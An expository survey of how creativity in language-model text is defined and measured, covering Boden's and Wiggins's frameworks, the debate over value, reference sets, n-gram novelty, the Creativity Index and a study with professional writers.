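# Measuring creativity as novelty and divergence in generated text, and the limits of the measure for cultural products

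## Boden's definition of creativity

Creativity is, roughly, the ability to produce things that are both new and valuable. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists all study it. Language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next word, now produce many stories, poems and recipes, and researchers want to know how creative the results are. Many of these researchers measure how far a text departs from a collection of earlier texts. Whether this measures creativity depends on what the word means. A common starting point is the definition by Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), a survey of the philosophical literature, her influence is greatest among people who study creativity in computers.

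### New, surprising and valuable

Boden (2004), in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, defines creativity as the ability to come up with "ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising ...". She counts poems, theories, jokes and recipes among ideas, and paintings, steam engines and penny whistles among artefacts. She also treats creativity as a matter of degree, so the sensible question is how creative an idea is and in which ways.

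Boden distinguishes two kinds of new idea. An idea is P-creative (P for "psychological") if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative (H for "historical") if, so far as anyone knows, no one has ever had it before. A song that a parent makes up for a sleepy baby, an example from *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009), may well be new only to the parent, whereas nobody had made the artist Kurt Schwitters's collages before him. Boden also describes a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The remark is not H-creative, because Shakespeare made the comparison first, but it would be odd to deny that the girl is imaginative. Every H-creative idea is also P-creative. Historians care about H-creativity, but Boden thinks P-creativity is the kind to study because she wants to explain how minds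 come up with ideas at all.

Novelty can also be judged at levels between one person's mind and the whole of history. Paul and Stokes, in *Attributing Creativity*, point out that a thing can be new to one field or place but old to human thought at large. A judgment of novelty therefore always depends on a comparison class, which for texts means a choice of reference set.

Boden distinguishes three sorts of surprise and ties them to three ways of being creative. She gives an everyday example, a 100-to-1 outsider winning the Derby, and an artistic one, the newspaper cartoons that drew Ken Livingstone, then mayor of London and known for keeping newts, with a newt's crest and tail.

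Boden is much less definite about value. She gives two meanings for "new" and three for "surprising", but writes that nobody could say how many "valuable" has. Values change over time. People who wore flared trousers in the 1960s were later embarrassed by them, and Van Gogh sold one painting in his lifetime. Values also differ between cultures, and people within a culture disagree about them. Boden concludes that many disagreements about whether something is creative are actually about whether it is valuable.

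### Conceptual spaces and the three kinds of creativity

Two of Boden's three kinds of creativity depend on what she calls a conceptual space, a structured style of thinking that people normally pick up from their culture or peer group. Examples include the limerick, a school of painting, a branch of chemistry and a national cuisine. Rules, mostly unwritten, define the space, and anything that follows them belongs to the style, much as any string of words that obeys English syntax is an English sentence. Some spaces are tiny, such as noughts and crosses, where people have long since played every possible move, while others, such as the sonnet, will never be exhausted.

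Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system or Shakespeare compares sleep to knitting. The pairing surprises us because it is improbable, like an outsider winning the Derby. Boden insists that an intelligible path must also connect the two ideas. In *Macbeth*, sleep mends a worried mind as a knitter mends a torn sleeve. In 2009 she thought this kind of creativity was the hardest for a computer, because no program then had the everyday knowledge that makes such pairings apt. Language models have since removed much of that obstacle, because they have learned a vast amount of this knowledge from text.

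Exploratory creativity means finding something new within an existing conceptual space. Boden compares it to turning off a motorway onto a lane you had never noticed, though it was on your map. For example, Dickens described Scrooge with a string of seven adjectives, which English grammar had always allowed. Such ideas are surprising because we hadn't realized that a familiar style had room for them.

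In transformational creativity, the maker changes the rules of the space. If all organic molecules are open strings of carbon atoms, benzene cannot be a ring. The chemist Friedrich August Kekulé changed this rule by allowing the string to close, and later chemists spent decades exploring the field this opened. Schoenberg similarly dropped the requirement that a piece of music keep to a home key. Such results astonish people because they had seemed impossible rather than just unlikely.

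Boden admits that the line between exploring and transforming is blurry, because any change to a rule, however small, makes something newly possible, and someone has to judge whether the change was superficial or fundamental. For measurement, it matters more that the three kinds of surprise relate differently to statistics. Surprise at something improbable, as in the Derby example, depends on frequencies, so a count of word patterns or a model's estimate of a text's likelihood can measure it fairly directly. A person has to know a style to be surprised that it allowed something, or that someone broke its rules successfully.

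### Wiggins's formal version

Boden never says exactly what the rules of a conceptual space are or how a mind moves about in it. The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins tried to pin this down. Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, uses a universe and three sets of rules:

- U, the universe, contains every possible artefact, finished or partial, including an empty one to start from.
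- R is the set of rules that picks the members of a conceptual space C out of U. In slightly simplified notation, C = R(U).
- T is the set of rules by which a particular maker searches.
- E is the set of rules that selects the artefacts worth having.

For limericks, U is the set of all texts that anyone could write, R limits these to five-line texts with the right rhymes and metre, T is one poet's working habit (such as finding the rhymes first), and E selects the funny ones. If X is everything the poet could ever reach by starting from a blank page and applying T repeatedly, then the poet's valued output is E(X).

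Boden did not distinguish R from T. Separating them lets Wiggins describe an expert organist and a struggling student who harmonise a chorale under the same rules of Bach's style but with very different techniques. He can also describe a limerick that R permits but a given poet has no way of reaching, so that it lies in C but not in X. To reach it, the poet has to change T, which is only a change to the poet's own method. A change to R, if others accept it, changes the rules for everyone working in the form.

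Wiggins also uses these symbols to distinguish ways a system can fail. If E(C) is empty, the style contains nothing of value. If E(C) has members but E(X) has none, the style contains something of value but the poet isn't finding it. If X extends outside C, the poet produces things that break the rules of the form. Wiggins calls this aberration, and "pointless" aberration when none of these rule-breaking results has value under E. Departing from a style and producing something good are therefore separate in his framework, and a system can do any amount of one without the other.

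In these terms, transformation is exploration at a higher level, where the maker searches among possible sets of rules instead of among possible limericks. Boden replied in 2009 that the two still differ, because exploring leaves the starting rules unchanged while transforming alters some of them. Wiggins also defends this distinction, and adds that a maker who transforms a space must in some sense be aware of its rules, since otherwise the change is a lucky accident.

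The framework has no symbol for surprise because Wiggins regards surprise as an emotion in whoever receives the work, not a property of the system that made it. He also deliberately leaves E unspecified, deferring the question of what makes an artefact valuable.

### The two-part definition and what it loses

Most psychologists use a shorter definition than Boden's. In 2012, Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger called it the standard definition, and it requires a creative thing to be original and effective. Other writers replace "effective" with "useful", "fit" or "appropriate", all of which mean roughly that the thing suits its purpose and setting. Boden sometimes uses a two-part definition too. In her 2009 article, she defines creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are novel and valuable, and mentions surprise only later, when she describes the effects of transformation.

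The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton thinks the missing word matters. Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, starts from the three tests that an invention must pass to earn an American patent: it must be new, useful and nonobvious. He reads "nonobvious" as Boden's "surprising" and proposes

C = N × U × S,

where creativity, novelty, utility and surprise each run from 0 to 1 (this U has nothing to do with Wiggins's universe). He multiplies because a zero anywhere should sink the whole. An aeroplane made of cinder blocks is highly original and will never leave the runway; a wheel invented in the twenty-first century works very well and is not new. If the terms were added, both would come out as creative.

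Without the surprise term S, an idea that any competent practitioner would have reached by routine counts for as much as one that nobody expected. A cook who swaps walnuts for pine nuts in a familiar sauce may have made something new and good but obvious. Simonton's own example is from physics. In 1887 the Michelson–Morley experiment failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists then supposed carried light. Lorentz and FitzGerald explained the result within classical physics by supposing that moving bodies contract. Einstein's special relativity led to the same equations from principles that did not involve the ether. Simonton counts the two accounts as equally novel and useful, so only surprise can explain why Einstein's seems more creative.

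The Einstein example is weaker than he makes it. Two theories can share their equations and differ in how new their ideas are, so a defender of the two-part definition could give Einstein a higher score for novelty. The walnut sauce is harder to answer this way, because it may never have been made before and still be the sort of thing any cook would think of.

The patent test also specifies who has to be surprised, which Boden leaves open. It uses a person of ordinary skill in the relevant art. Someone new to detective stories will be surprised by twists that an experienced reader expects, so any measure of surprise has to assume a particular reader, explicitly or by default.

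Simonton's numbers are illustrations, and he gives no procedure for finding N, U or S for an actual poem. In a preprint that introduces a newer scoring model, Kim notes that even the two-part definition still has no widely accepted formula.

### Whether value belongs in the definition

The usual argument for a value condition goes back to Kant's remark that there can be original nonsense. A random string of letters is new, but nobody would call it creative, so creativity must require something besides newness. Hills and Bird (2018), in *Creativity Without Value*, reply that this shows only that originality is insufficient, not that the other requirement is value. They propose imagination instead, which a meaningless string does not express.

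Examples also support their view. A torturer may devise new methods of torment, and we can sensibly call him creative while thinking that his creativity makes matters worse. The philosopher Berys Gaut replied that a creative thing need only be good of its kind, and a torture device can be good as a torture device. So Hills and Bird imagine a variation on the rack that kills too quickly to be good even for torture, but still took creativity to devise. They also cite Gottlob Frege's *Grundgesetze*, which tried to derive arithmetic from logic but turned out to contain a contradiction. Frege was surely creative in writing it, even though it failed at its purpose.

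They also discuss the astronomer William Herschel, who discovered Uranus but believed that the surface of the Sun was cool and inhabited. They find it implausible that one mental trait produced his good ideas and a different one his bad ideas. They add that an observer can recognise creativity without first assessing value, as with Stephenson's Britannia Bridge of 1850, whose wrought-iron tubes increased the longest span of its type from 10 metres to 140. The bridge is a poor example because they describe the tubes as making it strong enough for trains, which is already a judgement that the idea worked.

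Sánchez-Dorado (2020) answers them in *Novel & worthy*, arguing that "creative" is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that describes and evaluates at once. To call Maria dogmatic is to say that she holds strong beliefs and to criticise her for it, and the criticism is part of what the word means. In the same way, praise is part of what "creative" means. But the praise is limited, because a creative thing need only be "valuable-in-a-way", by the standards of some community, and may be false, useless or wicked in other respects. Herschel's false idea that the Sun is inhabited can be valuable in this limited way. Sánchez-Dorado agrees with Hills and Bird that a despicable crime can be creative, and that its creativity may well make it worse. But she thinks that calling it creative still concedes it a limited merit, and she finds it hard to imagine people using the word for a crime they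 knew to be totally ineffective.

If the inhabited Sun is valuable in some way, as her reply holds, the value condition excludes very little beyond nonsense and idle doodles. But she also notices that the Herschel argument is about a person's disposition, which helps settle the dispute. Hills and Bird argue convincingly that the same imagination produces a person's successes and failures. That doesn't make each failure a creative product, and someone who judges a story or a recipe is judging a product.

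Even without the value condition, a measure of newness would not be a measure of creativity. Hills and Bird replace value with four conditions: a creative person has many ideas, the ideas are original, they come from the imagination, and the person is motivated to carry them through. Three of these are facts about the maker that comparing texts cannot establish. In a companion article, *Against Creativity* (2018), they argue that greater creativity often conflicts with producing value. Dorin and Korb's definition in *Improbable Creativity* (2009), which requires neither perceived value nor cultural appropriateness, is closer to what a text measure could use.

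### Products and their makers

People apply the word "creative" to persons, processes and products. Boden defines creativity as an ability, so her definition describes whoever has it, but it requires what the ability produces to be new, surprising and valuable. Her three kinds of creativity are kinds of process.

Some philosophers hold that a product cannot be creative unless it came about in the right way. Gaut gives the example of someone who accidentally knocks over some paints in a studio, which spill onto a canvas and happen to form a beautiful and original picture. The picture meets the standard definition, but the person has not been creative. Paul and Stokes go further and argue that even judging a product creative involves an assumption about how it was made. An admirer explaining why a Jackson Pollock painting is creative, for example, will probably mention how he dripped and threw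 the paint. The psychologist Teresa Amabile takes the opposite view, that judges who find a product novel and appropriate for its domain do not need to know how it came about.

Generated text has sharpened this disagreement, because on the usual view a language model has no conscious intentions. In *Creativity Reconsidered*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) think creativity should no longer require intention. To show that usage has changed, they point out that the phrase "creative AI" has risen steeply in books since about 2017, and has also become more common in news articles. This is weak evidence because, as they concede, some of those uses may come from people denying that AI is creative. Their positive proposal is better. They propose that when we call a maker creative, we infer that it has the ability to produce new and valuable things again, and not at random. A machine that painted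 one fine picture and then broke down would not qualify. Stated intentions and repeated successes are both good evidence of this ability.

On that view, we can conclude little about a system from a single text it wrote, however good. If Paul and Stokes are right, learning who or what wrote a story may also change a reader's rating of it, but it won't change a number computed from the words alone.

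### Turning the concept into a measurement

To operationalise a concept is to replace it in a study with something an observer can measure. A school that wants to know how well its pupils read might count the words each child reads aloud correctly in a minute. The count is quick and repeatable and usually correlates with reading ability, but a child can pronounce every word on a page correctly without understanding any of it.

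Paul and Stokes suggest that the two-part definition is popular among psychologists because it is easy to turn into clear tests. An experimenter sets a problem, counts a response as valuable if it helps to solve the problem, and counts it as novel if it differs from what the same person did before. This is Boden's P kind of novelty. Other experimenters leave creativity undefined and ask a panel of experts to rate the work, with published authors rating stories and professional painters rating paintings. Psychologists call this the Consensual Assessment Technique. The ratings still take value into account, but they depend on the panel's taste.

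A novelty score for text measures newness, and perhaps surprise in the statistical sense. Value is harder to measure, and Boden saw why in programs that evolve coloured images by randomly changing their own rules. These programs easily produced transformations, but a person had to pick the best images at each generation because nobody could state our aesthetic values clearly enough for the program to apply them. An evolutionary program that located leaks in oil pipelines didn't need a person to make the selections, because its designers could define success exactly.

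## What a novelty score compares

A novelty score says how far a text lies from other texts, and it depends on three choices. Someone has to pick the reference set, decide what to compare (words, for instance, or plots), and choose a distance. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Modes*, score a text by its distance to the closest text in the reference set. In general form,

N(y) = the smallest value of d(f(y), f(r)) for any r in R,

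where y is the new text, R is the reference set, f turns a text into something comparable, such as a list of its words, and d is the distance.

### Representation and distance

The simplest way to represent a sentence is as a set of words, and a common distance between two sets is one minus the fraction of their combined words that they share. "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" contain five different words and share three, so their distance is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. "Time is a river" and "The years flow like water" share no words, so their distance is 1, the maximum. But most readers would say that the river and water sentences make the same comparison and the thief sentence makes a different one.

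Comparing ideas instead of words reverses the result. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 language models and had another model label what each response compared time to. Regardless of wording, 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river.

Other representations fall between these two. N-grams keep some of the word order. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual distance between embeddings is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, which is close to 0 for texts that mean nearly the same thing. *CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a test of creativity in computer programming, adds an embedding distance to a distance based on four-character sequences, to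 penalise lightly edited copies. *GENIE* (2026) compares stories with a population of texts that the user specifies, on features such as plot and setting.

The formula above uses only the nearest reference text, but some researchers average over the whole set, which can give a very different score. Suppose a poem is a word-for-word copy of one poem in a reference set of 100, and lies at a distance of 0.8 from each of the others. Its average distance is 0.79, which makes it look quite novel, but its distance to the nearest poem is 0.

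### One sentence against two reference sets

Consider the sentence "Elara the clockmaker climbed the stairs of the lighthouse." Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, give word counts that let us score it against two different sets. They had four language models write 20,000 stories from prompts as bare as "Write a story", and compared the results with 2,700 English-language novels published between 2007 and 2021. Converting their rates gives the number of words you would have to read, on average, to meet each of these words once:

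| Word | Published novels | Generated stories |
|---|---|---|
| Elara | more than 20 million | 820 |
| clockmaker | about 10 million | 9,300 |
| lighthouse | 180,000 | 330 |

This sentence is full of rare words when compared with the novels, but close to a cliché when compared with the generated stories, 51.2% of which mention a lighthouse and 13.1% the name Elara. Both columns use the same sentence, representation and measure of rarity, and differ only in the texts used for comparison.

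A reference set also goes out of date. *The Ghost Couple* (2026), a paper about names that language models keep repeating, reports that the full name "Elara Voss" did not appear before language models and now has more than 62 books on Amazon. The novels in the table stop at 2021, so a collection made today might well make Elara look less unusual.

### Novelty, diversity and tests of divergent thinking

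Diversity is how much the texts in one set differ from each other. Chen and colleagues define it as the expected distance between two responses that a model gives to the same prompt, so the calculation uses no outside reference set. A model that compares time to a river, a thief and money in different responses is fairly diverse, although all three metaphors are old. If it always compared time to a glacier, it would have almost no diversity, but its metaphor would be unusual, since only 22 of the 750 responses that Schaeffer and colleagues collected included a glacier.

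Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CreativityPrism*, tested 17 models on eight creative tasks and found that measures of diversity tended to correlate with each other, while measures of novelty did not. Models' scores for surprise in short stories correlated negatively (−0.25) with their scores for finding new solutions to coding problems. The researchers' explanation is that each task measures novelty against a different reference set. That is plausible, but writing a story and solving a coding problem also differ greatly as tasks, which may explain part of the result.

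Diversity can be calculated from a model's own outputs, but we need a comparison to know whether the result is high or low. A 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues, which introduced the phrase "Artificial Hivemind", treated an embedding similarity above 0.8 as a sign that responses to one prompt had converged. Its baseline was responses to unrelated prompts, which had a median similarity of about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter baseline, pairs of responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. These had a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Answers to one question are bound to resemble each other somewhat. The response pairs in the original paper still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained.

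Jiang and colleagues did not collect people's answers to the same prompts, so their study lacks a human baseline. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) does compare models with people, but on standard creativity tests instead of everyday prompts. On those tests, the models' responses were much more alike than the human ones.

Those standard tests mostly measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many varied ideas for an open-ended problem. One test is to list unusual uses for a common object, such as a bottle. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) points out that creativity researchers rely on these tests so heavily that people tend to equate divergent thinking with creativity. In the earlier results that *AGC-Bench* (2026) summarizes, the best language models generally match or beat the average person but fall short of the most creative people.

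The Divergent Association Task, a popular recent test, asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. Its score is the average embedding distance between pairs of words, usually among the first seven valid ones. The score measures diversity within a single answer and doesn't compare that answer with other people's or with the same respondent's earlier ones. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, found that GPT-5.4, the top scorer among their models, put "quasar" in 39 of its 40 answers, so its lists resembled each other even though the words within each list were varied.

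It's also easy to do well on this test without any creativity. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) drew nouns at random from a dictionary database, and no family of models scored higher than these random words. Schapiro and colleagues wrote a simple algorithm that picks words by their embedding distances. It scored 94.1, while people averaged 78.4 and models 81.1. Still, of the tests that Schapiro and colleagues tried, this one best predicted how well models did on creative-writing benchmarks. None of the tests significantly predicted how much a model's answers to open-ended prompts varied.

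### Which kind of "new" each reference set approximates

No available reference set exactly matches either P-creativity (new to the maker) or H-creativity (new in history).

A model's training corpus, the text it learned from, is relevant to both kinds of novelty. It holds a large part of what people have put online, so an idea's absence from it is some evidence that the idea is historically new. It is also the nearest thing to a record of what the model has been exposed to, which P-creativity depends on. However, the parts of a training corpus differ a great deal. In the data for OLMo 3, a model whose training data is public, Hamilton and Mimno found the name "Elara" about once per million words in web fiction and 108 times per million in the stories used in later training. A researcher who looked only at the web fiction would greatly underestimate how common the name was in the model's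 training.

Some researchers narrow the comparison to texts of the same kind. *CLIN* (2026), a method for scoring short Persian literary texts, multiplies a text's rarity in Persian generally by its novelty relative to its topic. For example, a nightingale in love with a rose would be odd in a Persian newspaper but is familiar in Persian love poetry.

Comparing an answer with human responses to the same prompt measures how unusual it is among the people who took part. Someone outside a group of a few hundred participants may have had the idea long ago, so the comparison can't establish H-creativity, which requires an idea to be new in human history. A comparison comes closer to that when the problem has a well-documented list of known solutions, as some mathematics and coding problems do.

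Comparing a text with other models' outputs doesn't approximate either of Boden's senses of novelty. A story about a dentist in Leeds might stand out among 20,000 generated stories but be ordinary among human ones. The comparison is suited instead to testing whether models all write alike.

Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, measure novelty against a model's own earlier outputs. They train a second model to write short hints that push the first towards unusual answers, and they measure how far these answers are from the ones the first model gave without hints. During training they use the average distance to eight earlier answers, and in the final evaluation they use the distance to the nearest of 64. They call what they are studying P-creativity, which they say requires only a record of the model's previous behaviour.

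A record of what someone has said leaves out what they have read, so that comparison doesn't quite capture Boden's idea. If a model quoted Shakespeare's line about sleep for the first time, the line could be far from all its earlier answers even though it had appeared many times in the training data. Albalak and colleagues warn that the scores also can't be used to rank models, because each model has its own baseline. A model that usually produces dull answers could earn a high score for an answer that another model gives routinely.

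### Whether the two kinds are converging

Albalak and colleagues also argue that, for language models, the distinction between P-creativity and H-creativity is "collapsing", because as models absorb more information, fewer ideas remain that are new to the model but old to humanity. The two kinds of novelty differ only for these ideas. If a model had absorbed every idea that anyone has had, anything new to the model would also be new to the world.

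The argument is strongest for fields such as modern mathematics, where people publish most results that matter. It is much weaker for anything that people pass on without writing it down. For example, a woman might learn a dish by watching her grandmother, who never wrote a recipe. If a model proposes the same dish, it will be absent from the training data and every other corpus, though the family has eaten it for generations. More training text can't close this gap, because no text records the dish. Handwritten cookbooks and unscanned local newspapers are a little different, since a model could be trained on them if someone digitised them.

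The gap will be widest for communities that teach by speech and demonstration, or that publish in languages with little text online, so a model is most likely to get undeserved credit for inventing their ideas. Boden qualifies H-creativity with the words "so far as we know", and whether a model's output counts as H-creative in these cases depends heavily on who "we" includes. Nobody can estimate how much is missing by studying the corpus, because the missing work has left no trace there.

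Another problem with using the argument to support these experiments is that it concerns everything a model has absorbed, while the experiments compare new answers with at most 64 old ones. Even if M covered all of W, an answer could differ from all 64 and still be something the model had absorbed and people had known for centuries.

### The society behind a reference set

Boden's H-creativity treats human history as a single record. Wiggins remarks that the same creative act could be only P-creative in one society and H-creative in another, and that only the H-creativity matters from the second society's point of view. Suppose a cook in a small Norwegian town puts chilli and salt on fresh mango without having heard of the combination, and nobody there has tasted it before. This is a historical first in the town, but in Mexico, where street vendors sell mango with chilli, it would be at most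 new to the cook.

Someone scoring the recipe has to choose which of these histories to compare it with. The mango would probably look novel against a reference set of Norwegian recipes but ordinary against Mexican ones. Using a large English-language web corpus is also a choice, because it mostly reflects the habits of people who write in English online. Some work on recipes makes the choice explicit by building a separate baseline for each country.

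Wiggins defines novelty as the absence of similar artefacts "in the context in which the artefact is produced". For the cook, that context is the town. A model's recipe might draw on text from dozens of countries, be generated in a data centre in Virginia and end up in a kitchen in Lagos, so its context is harder to identify. The researcher has to choose one, and that choice can determine whether the recipe counts as new.

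## Novelty as unseen wording

Many novelty scores depend only on a text's wording. A program searches a large corpus for short word sequences from the text, and the more sequences are missing from the corpus, the higher the novelty score. The method is popular because it can score thousands of texts at once without human readers.

### Counting unseen sequences

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words, so a ten-word sentence contains six overlapping 5-grams. The n-gram novelty of a text is the share of its n-grams that don't occur in the corpus. Thomas McCoy and colleagues introduced the measure to study how much language models copy from their training data. They found that GPT-2, an early model, copied some long passages and tended to lose coherence where its wording was most novel.

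The sentence "At the end of the day Grandmother married a lighthouse" contains six 5-grams. If the corpus contains the first six words as a phrase, but no sequence of five or more words that includes any of the later words, then two of the 5-grams are in the corpus and four are new. The 5-gram novelty is therefore 4/6, or 0.67. One of the five 6-grams is in the corpus, so the 6-gram novelty is 4/5, or 0.8. All four 7-grams are new, so the 7-gram novelty is 1.

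The result depends heavily on n, the number of words in each sequence. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used sequences of four, five and six words, because a large corpus contains nearly all shorter sequences and hardly any longer ones.

A low n-gram novelty score is more informative than a high one. Merrill, Smith and Elazar (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, suggest that n-gram novelty sets an upper limit on novelty of meaning, because a text that repeats someone's words probably repeats their meaning too. But new wording doesn't guarantee new meaning, since two sentences can share an idea without sharing a word, as the river metaphors did. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, make this objection to n-gram measures and add that nonsense is trivially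 novel by them.

Padmakumar and colleagues showed how easily a model can gain novelty this way. They varied the temperature of OLMo-7B, a setting that controls how often a model picks unlikely words. The share of unseen n-grams kept rising with the temperature, but beyond a certain point the quality of the stories, poems and practical solutions fell sharply. They therefore score a text by the harmonic mean of its originality o (the share of unseen n-grams) and its quality q:

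2oq / (o + q).

A gibberish poem with an originality of 1 and a quality of 0.1 scores only 0.18. Like Simonton's multiplication, the formula prevents a high value for either originality or quality from making up for a very low value for the other. But the quality rating comes from another language model, GPT-4o, whose ratings correlated only moderately with people's (0.53 to 0.62, depending on the task).

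### The Creativity Index

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, proposed the best-known measure of this type, the Creativity Index. It counts words instead of sequences. The L-uniqueness of a text is the share of its words that lie in no sequence of L or more words found in the corpus, and the index adds up these shares over a range of L:

Creativity Index = uniq(a) + uniq(a + 1) + … + uniq(b),

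where uniq(L) is the L-uniqueness and a and b are the smallest and largest values of L. For the sentence about Grandmother, the two ways of counting give these values:

| Length (n or L) | n-gram novelty | L-uniqueness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/10 = 0.4 |
| 6 | 4/5 = 0.8 | 4/10 = 0.4 |
| 7 | 4/4 = 1.0 | 10/10 = 1.0 |

The six-word match counts when L is 5 or 6, leaving four of the ten words uncovered in each case. When L is 7 the match is too short to count, so all ten words are unique. The index over these three values of L is 0.4 + 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.8, out of a possible 3. Lu, Sclar and colleagues normally summed from 5 to 12, which would give the sentence 6.8 out of 8.

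Checking every possible sequence in a long text would be slow. Their search program skips many of these checks because if a sequence is missing from the corpus, any longer sequence containing it must be missing too. The number of searches therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. The program can also count near matches by using embeddings to check whether each word in one phrase has a close counterpart in the other, which catches some paraphrases.

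Hemingway's novels would score close to zero because the web contains so many copies and quotations of them. To correct for this, the researchers took each human text older than the corpus and, before scoring it, removed every document from the corpus that seemed to copy, quote or cite it.

In the original experiments, the index was on average 66.2% higher for professional authors and well-known speakers than for language models. The gap was 52.2% for novels, 31.1% for poems and 115.3% for speeches. These figures are out of date because they come from ChatGPT, LLaMA 2 and other models of that generation. The researchers tested GPT-4 separately because its training data ran about two years past the end of the corpus. They compared it with text generated by three other models, a test that mostly measures whether GPT-4 writes like other models. Human novelists scored 30.3% higher.

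Classic literature also scored 21.6% higher on the index than popular young adult fiction. Lu, Sclar and colleagues suggest that complex themes, innovative techniques and rich language explain the difference. But Dickens's English is also a century and a half old, and most of the web is recent, so his old-fashioned phrasing would raise his score even in a dull passage.

### How much the settings matter

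Lu, Sclar and colleagues found that training a model on people's preferences lowered its Creativity Index by 30.1% on average. The drop was only 8.9% when near matches also counted, so much of the change was probably in phrasing. Padmakumar and colleagues found the opposite. In single lines of poetry, the share of unseen 5-grams was 0.41 for the basic OLMo-7B and 0.71 for the instruction-tuned version. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the reference set explains the disagreement, because they compared the text with the models' own training data while Lu, Sclar and colleagues used a general web corpus. The tasks also differed, and Padmakumar and colleagues had only one pair of models. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) list this disagreement among several contradictory findings about models' creativity, and suspect that the cause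 is ambiguity in how researchers operationalise the concept.

The measured gap between human and generated text also depends on the range of L. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by a different group, averages L-uniqueness instead of summing it, so its scores run from 0 to 1. With L set only to 5, film plots by people scored 0.48 and generated plots 0.26. Averaged over all values of L from 5 to 11, the scores were 0.87 and 0.78. Nearly every sequence of ten or eleven words is new whoever wrote it, so the long sequences add almost the same amount to both scores and hide most of the difference.

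The same study tested whether the index could distinguish creative ideas from conventional ones. The researchers took practical problems that people had solved by using everyday objects in unconventional ways, generated conventional solutions for comparison, and reworded both kinds in a consistent style. The unconventional solutions scored 0.76 and the conventional ones 0.75. Introductions to accepted and rejected research papers both scored 0.71. The index did separate "creative" from "uncreative" film plots, but the researchers had labelled the human plots creative and the generated ones uncreative. That result shows that the index can distinguish human wording from generated wording, which is much easier than distinguishing a good idea from a routine one.

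N-gram scores remain in use despite these problems. Chen and colleagues used them in November 2026 to make their results comparable with earlier work. They warned that the scores can reward new wording without new ideas and may depend on a text's length.

### Asking professional writers

In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested unseen wording against the judgement of 26 professional writers. They recruited the writers through leading American creative-writing programmes and a freelance platform, and paid them about $100 for every ten passages.

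The human passages were 50 extracts of about 400 words each from fiction in the *New Yorker*. The researchers gave a one-sentence summary of each extract to one of two open models, OLMo or the newer and larger OLMo-2, which wrote a passage of similar length in the author's style. They chose these models because the training data is public, so they could check what wording the models had seen.

A program split the passages into short expressions, mostly at punctuation marks, and highlighted about half of them. The writers judged whether each highlighted expression made sense on its own, fit the context, and seemed novel, meaning unusual, surprising or otherwise original. An expression counted as creative for a writer only if that writer answered yes to all three. The writers could also mark creative expressions that the program had not highlighted. They made 8,618 annotations of 2,783 different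 highlighted expressions, including those from a later test of two commercial models.

This is close to the standard definition of creativity, but it splits appropriateness into two parts. It also replaces judgements of whole texts with judgements of single phrases, for which a score based on wording should be most likely to work.

The researchers measured n-gram novelty by perplexity instead of the share of unseen sequences. For each word, they found the longest run of words immediately before it that occurs in the training data, and calculated how often the word follows that run. If the data contains "married a" 1,000 times but never "Grandmother married a", and "lighthouse" follows "married a" once, then "lighthouse" gets a probability of 1/1,000. An expression made of such improbable words has high perplexity.

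Expressions with more novel wording were more likely to be rated creative. Each increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of perplexity multiplied the odds of a creative rating by 1.96. However, about 91% of the ratings in the most novel quarter were not creative, because writers rarely rated anything creative. In the fitted model, a typical writer had about a 3.6% chance of rating an expression of average novelty from a *New Yorker* story as creative. That chance rose to about 6.8% at one standard deviation above average novelty and about 12.5% at two.

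The 91% figure therefore makes the measure look somewhat worse than it is. When an outcome is rare, even a useful predictor will usually be wrong about the individual cases it picks out. The figure also counts each writer's rating separately, so an expression that impressed one writer but not the others adds mostly failures. If we count expressions instead, 79% of those in the most novel quarter impressed no writer. That is still far too many for the score to be useful for picking out creative phrases.

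The measure also missed creative writing. About a quarter of the expressions that writers judged creative had below-average novelty, and 8% were in the least novel quarter. One of them was "you're the ugliest woman I've ever seen". Plenty of people have written those words, but here they interrupted an innocuous description of a date, and the writer who marked them praised the surprising turn. Searching a corpus for the phrase could not have revealed what made it creative. The example also counts against treating n-gram novelty as a strict upper limit on other kinds of novelty, since familiar words had a new effect in this story.

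### New wording that doesn't fit

The researchers also tested whether expressions with more novel wording were less likely to suit their context, leaving out those that made no sense even in isolation. For the human writers, novelty made no detectable difference. For OLMo-2, each standard deviation increase in novelty reduced the odds that an expression fitted its context by about 38%, and for OLMo by about 16%.

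The evidence is much stronger for OLMo-2 than for OLMo. OLMo's decline was statistically significant by itself, but its slope did not differ significantly from the human one. At average novelty, OLMo-2's expressions were more likely to fit than the human ones, and its problems were concentrated in its unusual phrases.

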